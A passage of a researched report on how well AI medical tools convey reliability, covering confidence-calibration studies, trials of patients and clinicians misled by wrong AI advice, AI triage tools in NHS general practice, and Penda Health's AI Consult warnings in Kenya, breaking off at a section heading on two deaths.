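Newer models are better calibrated, but calibration still varies by model and subject. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. The study grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. The gap was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini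 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 (90% against 91%) but overconfident. The average gap was 4 points for questions about skin and 14 for social and preventive medicine. A model that is well calibrated overall can therefore still be badly overconfident in one specialty.

A small gap between stated confidence and accuracy doesn't show that the confidence figure is useful. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), simple rescaling of confidence scores removed most of the calibration error in two strongly overconfident models, but withholding the least confident answers helped substantially only for the more accurate model.

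Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, and the newest models in it date from 2025. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) tested something closer to everyday use, explanations of radiology written for patients. Stated certainty had almost no correlation with accuracy, and 88.4% of the answers with the worst accuracy score were given with high confidence. That share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. Current models are more accurate than these, and their confidence percentages may be more informative too, but a provider would need to test that for the specific model and task.

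### Members of the public with a chatbot

The largest of the experiments on people is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. For each, they agreed whether the right course of action was self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

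The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of three models or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
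|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

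Some of the loss occurred because participants left out details. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more later.

The rest of the loss is more relevant to confidence. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. In one extreme case, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that slightly different wording would have reversed the advice.

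Bean and colleagues did not vary how confident the chatbots sounded, so the trial can't show how much their tone affected participants' decisions. One participant did explain a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is a better check than tone.

The team also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong. The human participants were not ill, and the models date from 2024. Later models working alone would probably do better on the scenarios, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether that would help the people using them.

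### Lay people's trust in inaccurate answers

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how lay readers judge medical answers. They had GPT-3, a much older model than current ones, answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website, so each question had an AI answer too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then ran three online experiments, each with about 100 people who read ten question-and-answer pairs.

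In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time and were as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones. In the second experiment, they rated answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
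| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The inaccurate AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on every measure, though those differences could be due to chance. In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labelled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers but made no detectable difference to trust in the inaccurate ones.

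The comparison with doctors is less worrying than it sounds. The "low accuracy" answers included some that most of the physicians rated "maybe", and some of those would be harmless. The doctors had also typed short replies on a website, and one that Shekar and colleagues reproduce, about taping an American football player's fingers, is full of typing errors. Readers found the AI answers easier to understand and may have favoured them for that reason. Favouring clear writing is reasonable, but it doesn't help readers spot mistakes in clearly written answers.

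### Clinicians given wrong advice

Concern about wrong advice to clinicians predates chatbots. In 2023 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, an experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues. At the time, many people hoped that an AI tool's explanations would help clinicians notice its mistakes.

The Hospitalist reports that between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was the cause. Of these clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

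According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the results, an ordinary model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the harm.

A team in Lahore ran a similar test with a language model in the summer of 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

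Doctors given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed cases was probably larger. Flawed recommendations lowered scores even though the doctors had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether training helped.

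The 14-point gap reflects more than automation bias because the comparison group had correct advice throughout. It includes the help that the other doctors missed as well as any harm from being misled. That help can be substantial. In an earlier trial by the same team, which the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) describes, doctors scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. To isolate the harm, researchers need to know how doctors do on the same cases without AI. A later Jabbour trial, described below, measured this.

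### Whether better explanations help

Later studies support the 2023 finding for explanations that highlight parts of an image. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when the tool also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced the prediction. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

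Written explanations may work differently. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as a list of five possibilities with short reasons. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were 5 points more accurate than those without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

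Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with a bare diagnosis, so the reasoning did little to protect them from errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75%. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it disappeared when the team looked only at cases where all three forms of GPT-4's answer were right or all three were wrong.

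Better reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a 2026 study from Seoul in which ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from OpenAI models. Higher-quality reasoning lowered readers' odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by about a fifth, but raised their odds of accepting an incorrect one by about 70%. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma, with a persuasive description of the scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

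Studies that include only correct advice can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but all the advice in it was correct.

### Showing how reliable the advice is

Riley and colleagues want prediction models to come with information about uncertainty, and other proposals would replace percentages with frequencies, such as "8 in 100 people like you". None of the experiments here tested how either format affects people's decisions.

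The closest is a trial of a warning display by the Lahore team. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models, so it did not depend on ChatGPT's own account of its confidence. (Colour warnings to clinicians in Kenya, covered later, also came from a language model.)

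Doctors with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The published summary does not report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. But half of the advice was correct, so the gain from catching errors must have outweighed any harm from doubting good advice, which makes this the most encouraging result among these remedies.

It is unclear which part of the display helped, or whether it would work as well on errors that researchers had not planted. Other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. Omar and colleagues warn that combining models with the same faults could amplify overconfidence.

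A simpler option is to express the uncertainty in words. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which this reduced over-reliance on language models' answers. Less reliance improves decisions only if people become more doubtful of wrong answers than of right ones.

### Declining to answer

A tool could also withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers who study this usually assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

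Each clinician treated nine vignette patients with acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar. One group saw every score. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores, and first had to confirm they understood that it did not suggest the diagnosis was either present or absent. The results below cover only the diagnoses whose scores were hidden from the second group.

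| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Did not treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores lowered accuracy by 12 points compared with having no AI, which is a clearer measure of harm than the Lahore trial's. Withholding those scores returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI, but clinicians still missed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong scores. They may have taken the lack of a score for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. For these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

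Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests experience might help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

The experiment gave the tool an advantage because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real tool would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some wrong scores and hide more correct ones.

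### Listing alternatives

A tool that lists several possible diagnoses may not be safer than one that gives a single answer, even though doctors learn to make such lists so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possibilities from an AI tool gained only 2.5 points over those without AI, a difference that could be chance. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they chose it anyway in 63% to 80% of cases, more than twice as often as radiologists who saw a single diagnosis and nothing else.

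One explanation Spitzer and colleagues offer is that a list of five diagnoses may look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. This fits the figures, but the comparison is rough. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list and in five when it gave a single answer, so the radiologists were not always shown the same mistakes. Lists also worked poorly for the public in Bean and colleagues' trial, because participants could not pick out the correct suggestions.

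### Asking for the clinician's own judgement first

Clinicians who commit to an answer before they see the tool's advice can compare the two, but they may then ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. If the same is true of language models, asking for a judgement first could protect doctors from wrong advice only by making them less responsive to all advice.

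Reading the case first is not enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice. In the 2025 Jabbour trial, clinicians reviewed the patient's details before the scores appeared, and wrong scores still lowered their accuracy. The Seoul readers recorded an initial diagnosis before they saw the model's suggestion. In a case of mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, three of five readers started with the wrong diagnosis and all five ended with the right one. The readers who accepted the wrong sarcoma diagnosis had also recorded an initial diagnosis first. A fair test would randomly assign clinicians to see the advice before or after they commit to an answer, and report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

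## AI triage in the NHS App and in English general practice

Those experiments used invented patients, but general practices in England already use triage tools with real patients, and NHS England plans to offer one to everyone who uses the NHS App. Most of the published results are about waiting times and phone queues, so they provide very little evidence of how often the tools miss an emergency.

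### The tool announced in July 2026

The government's ten-year health plan of July 2025 promised an AI tool called My NHS GP, which was meant to direct people who needed non-urgent care, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS App to include pharmacy finder*. A year later NHS England announced that it would speed up the rollout. The tool asks about the patient's problem and adapts its questions to the answers. It then either directs the patient to a GP appointment, pharmacy, A&E, community service or self-care advice, or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise the request, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. It is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all NHS App users by April 2028. The first 200,000 are in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*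 (2026).

Even a tool for non-urgent care has to recognise emergencies, because patients often don't know whether their problem is urgent. For example, someone having a heart attack may report indigestion.

It is unclear how often a clinician will check the result. HTN reports that the tool writes a summary, which a clinician reviews before the practice phones or texts the patient. NHS England's description suggests that some patients will go straight to a service without anyone checking the advice first.

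The pilot took place at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. NHS England reports that 29% fewer people queued on the phone and that patient satisfaction held steady. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. If patients switch from the phone to the app, the phone queue can get shorter without reducing the practice's workload.

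The announcement contains no safety figures, such as an under-triage rate or a count of patients whose urgency a clinician had to raise. The 29% reduction in the phone queue does not indicate whether the tool missed any emergencies.

James Murray, then health secretary, said he was "certain" that the technology would get patients to the right care faster. Health organisations were more cautious, though mostly about productivity and strategy. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reports that Lynn Woolsey of the Royal College of Nursing warned of "overstated, overly optimistic assessments" of what AI would save. Tim Horton of the Health Foundation, a think tank, wanted a long-term strategy for AI across the NHS. The Medical Protection Society had warned in June that patients could sue doctors and the NHS over AI tools' mistakes.

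Responding to a Tony Blair Institute report, the president of the Royal College of General Practitioners expressed concern about AI without appropriate clinical oversight, according to the College's news page on 3 December. The comment was not about the NHS App tool, but it applies to any version of the tool that sends patients elsewhere before a clinician has looked at their answers.

### Smart Triage and Patchs

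Smart Triage, made by the company Rapid Health, is already in use. It asks patients questions, assigns an urgency and lets them book an appointment without waiting for staff to read the request. It is separate from My NHS GP, although patients can reach both through the NHS App. HT World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* (2026) reports that Smart Triage became available in the app to more than a million patients in April, and that those who need an appointment can choose from 61 slots on average.

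Patchs is an online form on which patients describe their problem in their own words. Its optional AI Triage feature reads the text and flags urgent and emergency requests for staff. It also advises those patients, for example to go to the emergency department, so that someone with a dangerous symptom doesn't have to wait for the practice to open the form.

Smart Triage is a set of customisable rules with no machine learning, according to 2024 slides from BCS, the professional body for computing, although news reports call it "AI-powered". Such a system responds to a danger sign only if someone has written a question that reveals it and a rule that acts on the answer. It does not estimate its own confidence, so it passes doubtful cases to a person only if someone has written a rule for that too. According to the slides, practices can adapt the pathways and choose whether a clinician oversees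 the results, so two practices could handle the same account of chest pain differently. Before switching it on, a practice needs to know which answers stop a booking and who then contacts the patient.

The trial registration for Patchs, ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), describes flags for urgent and emergency requests but no separate signal for doubtful ones. An ambiguous request that isn't flagged therefore looks the same as a clearly routine one. Staff still deal with unflagged requests, so a missed emergency should eventually reach a person. But staff could start to treat a missing flag as reassurance, as clinicians in the 2025 Jabbour trial may have done when the tool withheld a score.

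Both approaches can suggest confidence without giving a percentage. For example, a patient who can choose from dozens of appointments may reasonably assume that any of them is soon enough.

### What the Smart Triage results measured

The main evidence for Smart Triage comes from its use at The Groves Medical Centre in New Malden between October 2023 and February 2024. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports that the wait for a pre-bookable appointment fell from 11 days to 3, and that the practice delivered 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone. *Rapid Health Smart Triage Review (2026)*, on iatroX's commercial blog, adds that the system allocated 91% of appointments without staff involvement and that calls at peak hours fell by 47%.

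These are large improvements for patients. Waiting 11 days has its own risks, and a practice that cuts the wait to three days may catch some illnesses earlier.

The most ambiguous result is the fall in urgent same-day requests from 62% of demand to 19%. The system may have "correctly identified" that most of the requests were not clinically urgent, as iatroX concludes, and practices had good reason to think that many same-day requests could wait. But the same-day share would also fall if the tool under-triaged patients. To distinguish correct triage from under-triage, someone would have to follow the patients whom Smart Triage moved to a later appointment and count how many got worse, went to A&E or needed an emergency admission.

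The evaluation was independent of Rapid Health. iatroX's *Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS* reports that Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional innovation organisation, funded it. Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports that the organisation's chief executive, who is also a GP, has publicly praised Smart Triage. That is no reason to doubt the waiting times, but a study of missed emergencies would be more convincing if its funder had no role in promoting such tools.

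### Agreement between AI and GPs in 649 patients

A study of a third system, Visiba Triage, comes closer to measuring safety. *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* compared the tool's urgency ratings with those of GPs, using same-day appointment requests from 649 UK patients between January and June 2024. The tool used a modified version of the Manchester Triage System with eight urgency levels. Its rating matched the GPs' in 83.7% of cases, and when they differed, the tool's was more often the higher one. GPs did not reclassify any of the tool's non-urgent cases as emergencies. The abstract lists no funder, which matters because Visiba Triage is a commercial product.

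The study also reports a kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the kappa of 0.69 is the ordinary, unweighted version, then with an observed agreement of 83.7% it implies a chance agreement of about 47%. Chance agreement would have been 12.5% if the patients had been spread evenly over eight levels. Most patients must therefore have fallen into a few levels, and the 83.7% mainly reflects how the tool did on those. The tool could be much better or worse at the rare levels, which include the emergencies.

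The study found no missed emergencies, which is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if the tool had rated all 649 patients non-urgent, finding no emergencies among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 200. The tool rated only some of them non-urgent, so the true rate could be higher. All the patients had asked to be seen that day, so the study didn't cover people who ask for a routine appointment and mention a dangerous symptom in passing.

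A larger study of the same kind would still measure whether the tool agrees with GPs, not what happens to patients. If the GP and the tool both rate a headache as non-urgent, that counts as agreement, even if the patient has a brain haemorrhage that night. If the tool correctly identifies an emergency that the GP misses, that counts as over-triage. Agreement also rises if GPs see the tool's rating before they give their own.

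GPs don't always agree on how urgent a case is. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, an older test of a triage system from the company Babylon, allowed for this by asking a doctor to set a range of acceptable urgency levels for each vignette. Babylon's system chose a level at or above the minimum acceptable one 97.0% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the doctors. People make triage mistakes too, so a fair trial needs to compare both human and AI decisions with what happens to the patients.

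### Studies of real patients in other countries

The Manchester researchers found no real-patient studies of general practice in an earlier set of 22, so they searched more widely. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, October 2026) found four such studies, none from the UK. All four tested fixed rules or decision trees, and no study of machine learning or generative AI met the criteria.

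| Country and setting | Patients compared | Compared with | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, walk-in health centres | 877 | Nurse's assessment | 17.2% |
| Canada, primary care and emergency departments | 581 | Physician's assessment | 2%, counting only potentially harmful errors |
| Netherlands, out-of-hours primary care | 126 | Telephone nurse's advice | 11% |
| US, COVID-19 self-triage | 16 who went to an emergency department | Attendance within 48 hours | 2 of 16 |

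The Finnish study shows how much a safety figure depends on the definition of "safe". It reported that 97.6% of assessments were safe, even though the tool gave 151 of the 877 patients (17.2%) a lower urgency than the nurse did. The researchers counted 130 of those 151 as safe because the difference was too small to turn an urgent case into a non-urgent one. They reviewed the other 21 individually and found that none had compromised the patient's safety. That review is reassuring, and more useful than either percentage, since a supplier could quote "97.6% safe" and a critic "17.2% under-triaged" from the same data.

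Alamoudi and colleagues combined three of the four studies and found a safe triage rate of 90.8%, with a 95% interval from 31.9% to 99.5%. The interval is too wide to help decide whether to buy a tool, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. None of the four studies measured harm to patients directly or followed them long term, and none checked whether the tool was less accurate for some groups.

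A lack of reported harm in England is not strong evidence of safety either. According to a July 2024 report in MediFormatica, a national safety investigation found under-reporting of incidents involving GPs' online consultation tools.

### The trials of Patchs and the Oxford evaluation

The University of Manchester's trial of Patchs, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, should provide better evidence about delays. The trial randomly assigns at least 40 practices that already use Patchs either to get AI Triage straight away or to continue without it for a year. The researchers planned to collect at least 2,928 urgent and emergency requests and measure the share that practices were late to complete. They also planned to study accuracy, workload, cost, and whether the tool works equally well for different groups of patients. The trial was due to finish on 30 April 2026,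 but the ISRCTN registry lists no results.

The practice staff and patients whom the researchers consulted chose delay as the main outcome, and delay is more closely related to patient safety than the length of a phone queue. However, the trial counts a request as urgent only if practice staff classify it that way, so it leaves out any emergency that both the AI and the staff miss. An AI flag may also persuade staff to call a borderline request urgent, which would change the mix of cases in the AI group. Because practices in the comparison group can ask for AI Triage at any time, the trial may underestimate the tool's effect.

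A second Manchester study aims to improve the AI itself. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* describes a four-year project using anonymised data from about 227,000 patients. The researchers will build four kinds of model, from a simple statistical formula to a large language model, and test the best ones silently at practices that have AI Triage switched off. In silent testing, a tool runs on live cases but staff don't see its output, so it can't influence their decisions. This removes one problem with agreement studies, but the models are still compared with staff decisions. According to the summary, AI is already in use in the NHS, but "we don't know how accurate it is".

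The University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND Europe are evaluating AI triage across the NHS, including plans for the NHS App. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation, which consists of interviews, workshops and a literature review and should end in January 2027. It is designed to show how practices use these tools, who benefits, and how the NHS should monitor them. It has no results yet and will not produce a new estimate of missed emergencies. NHS England announced the faster rollout about six months before the evaluation was due to finish.

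The protocol describes final triage decisions as still subject to human review. This is hard to reconcile with The Groves, where the software allocated 91% of appointments without staff. The protocol may count the appointment itself as review, since a clinician sees the patient then, but by that point the patient has already waited for as long as the software allowed.

### The phone queue as the alternative

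The usual alternative to these tools is the "8am scramble", when patients all phone at once for that day's appointments. Appointments go to whoever gets through first, so a person with a minor rash may get the last one while someone with worsening breathlessness gives up or can't call because they are at work. The practice never hears from the people who hang up, so it can't count the emergencies among them.

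Moving requests online doesn't solve this unless somebody sorts them by urgency. According to the *'AI Triage Impact' Research Protocol* (2024), practices can receive many forms at once and struggle to tell which patients need urgent help. A tool that moved even half of the urgent requests to the top would help those patients, as long as staff still read the others as promptly as before.

More than four in five patients were also unsure whom to contact in the NHS about their care, according to Royal College of General Practitioners polling reported in October 2026. Painter, Leung and colleagues, doctors who evaluated Visiba Triage in a group of UK practices, write in *AI enabled triage at the front door of primary care* that about 44% of primary care appointments in England are for urgent same-day review, many of which clinicians think could wait. If a tool can safely move some of those patients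 to a pharmacy or a later appointment, sicker people can have the slots. NHS England has also argued that there isn't the money to meet demand in other ways.

These are good reasons to try AI triage, and they mean it would be unfair to compare it with perfect triage. They don't show that a particular tool does better than a receptionist with a list of danger signs, an option practices could also test.

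### People who cannot use the tools

Online access doesn't help everyone equally. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review which found that younger, richer and better-educated patients made more use of internet consultations. In the Visiba study, patients aged 60 or over had about a quarter of the odds of reporting higher satisfaction. Older people are more likely to be seriously ill, so a tool that suits them badly could fail many of the patients who most need urgent care.

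Local Healthwatch bodies, which represent patients, surveyed 1,709 people in 19 areas about the NHS App and giving feedback on services. Their report, described in Healthwatch Kingston's *I would worry feedback may prejudice my care* (2026), came out before the July announcement and notes that digital exclusion most affects older and disabled people, carers, people with limited literacy and those on low incomes. Shaw and colleagues add that even confident users run into forms that time out, illogical questions, or screens that are hard to use with poor eyesight or stiff hands. Willingness is also a problem, as only 49% of people in the Health Foundation's polling said they would use My NHS GP.

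NHS England says patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways. The Royal College of General Practitioners wants the same wherever practices offer online access, and its May 2026 statement lists phone and face-to-face contact alongside online tools. A shorter phone queue could help people who can't use the app get through sooner, so the Wealden Ridge result may benefit them too.

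Callers may have worse access to appointments than app users even when the phone line is open. If app users can book around the clock, the best slots may be gone by the time a caller gets through. Receptionists could enter callers' answers into the same system, so that the practice allocates all appointments by urgency. This takes staff time, which reduces the savings, and a caller who struggles to describe symptoms may still be rated as less urgent than they are. Practices could check for this by comparing under-triage rates between callers and app users, and by age, language and disability.

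Practices also need another way for patients to reach them when the technology fails. In autumn 2026, the closure of the supplier Silicon Practice left GPs without access to their websites.

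## AI Consult in Kenya: green, yellow and red warnings to clinicians

AI Consult checks what a clinician writes during the consultation and warns about possible mistakes, whereas the tools in English general practice sort patients before a clinician sees them. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and often has no senior colleague to consult. Two large studies have compared officers with and without the tool. Both found that officers recorded better decisions with it, but neither found a clear improvement in patients' health.

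### From the notes to a colour

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record and moves on, software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name or other identifiers. The model checks the vital signs and main complaint, then the history and examination, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. Each check returns one colour, a reason and a suggested action.

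| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees | Example from the model's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | A recommended antibiotic for a confirmed bladder infection |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the officer may open | The right antibiotic for mild pneumonia, but perhaps for too few days |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing | Only paracetamol for a severely dehydrated child |

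A red can appear even when the patient is not dangerously ill. The first check, on vital signs and the main complaint, returns a red for a possible emergency, such as very high blood pressure and a severe headache in late pregnancy, but it can also return one because nobody has recorded the breathing rate of a child with a cough and difficulty breathing. The treatment check rates the clinician's plan, so the right treatment for a very sick patient should get a green, even after a red on the first check. Red covers problems that are likely as well as problems that would be serious, so the clinician has to read the text of the warning to find out which kind it is.

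In one visit, an officer diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old. AI Consult gave a red warning that the blood tests showed anaemia, and the officer added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. The warning included no objection to the tonsillitis diagnosis, although the child's strep test was negative.

### Tuning the warnings

An earlier version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice, so Penda made the 2025 version run automatically.

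Penda first planned to run the checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. If the checks run too early, the model flags gaps in notes that the officer is still writing. Penda settled on running them when the officer leaves a field. Testing also exposed a loop in which closing one red pop-up triggered a check of half-written notes, which could produce another red pop-up.

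The instructions to GPT-4o define each colour in words and examples, not by a score, so Penda changes a threshold by rewriting the instructions. For instance, it made missing vital signs a red warning. It loosened the threshold for gaps in the patient's history, because acting on every such warning would have changed how officers worked too much. Penda also added the green tick because officers had been waiting to see whether a warning was coming, and it cut the average response time to under three seconds.

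Red warnings still interrupted visits often, even though they were meant for safety-critical problems. At the start of the 2025 study, 45% of visits with the tool had a red warning on the first check of at least one part of the record, and 35% did at the end. Some officers complained of alert fatigue, and one said the advice kept changing.

### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics from the end of January to mid-April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. From March onwards, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (95% interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%).

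The published figures imply that the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in about 35% and 29%. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* suggests that the unusually high baseline error rate and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Because the doctors didn't know which group a visit came from, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference and is unlikely to have created one.

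A bigger problem is that they saw only the notes. Officers with the tool wrote more (about 600 characters per visit by the end, against 490 for those without it), and the same decision can look better when it is documented more fully.

The groups also differed in the support they received. Penda ran AI Consult for the comparison group without showing officers the warnings, so it knew which ones they would have received. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red problem unresolved, so showing the warnings had made little difference. From March, Penda coached the officers who had the tool, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and told each officer how they ranked on unresolved reds. The unresolved share then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group.

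Before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. The 16% and 13% reductions therefore reflect the combined effect of the tool and a campaign to get clinicians to use it. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls Penda's work with the officers crucial for uptake. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes.

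### What a green tick is worth

Korom and colleagues also compared the doctors' ratings with the last colour shown for each part of the visit or, in the comparison group, the colour that would have been shown.

| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

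The colours ranked diagnoses and treatments in the right order, but they did not show whether the officer had ordered the right tests. The doctors still found an error in a third of the treatment plans that GPT-4o had marked green. The doctors often disagreed, so some of those errors are matters of opinion. But an officer who takes the green tick as confirmation may stop looking for mistakes.

### Two deaths, and advice that was itself harmful

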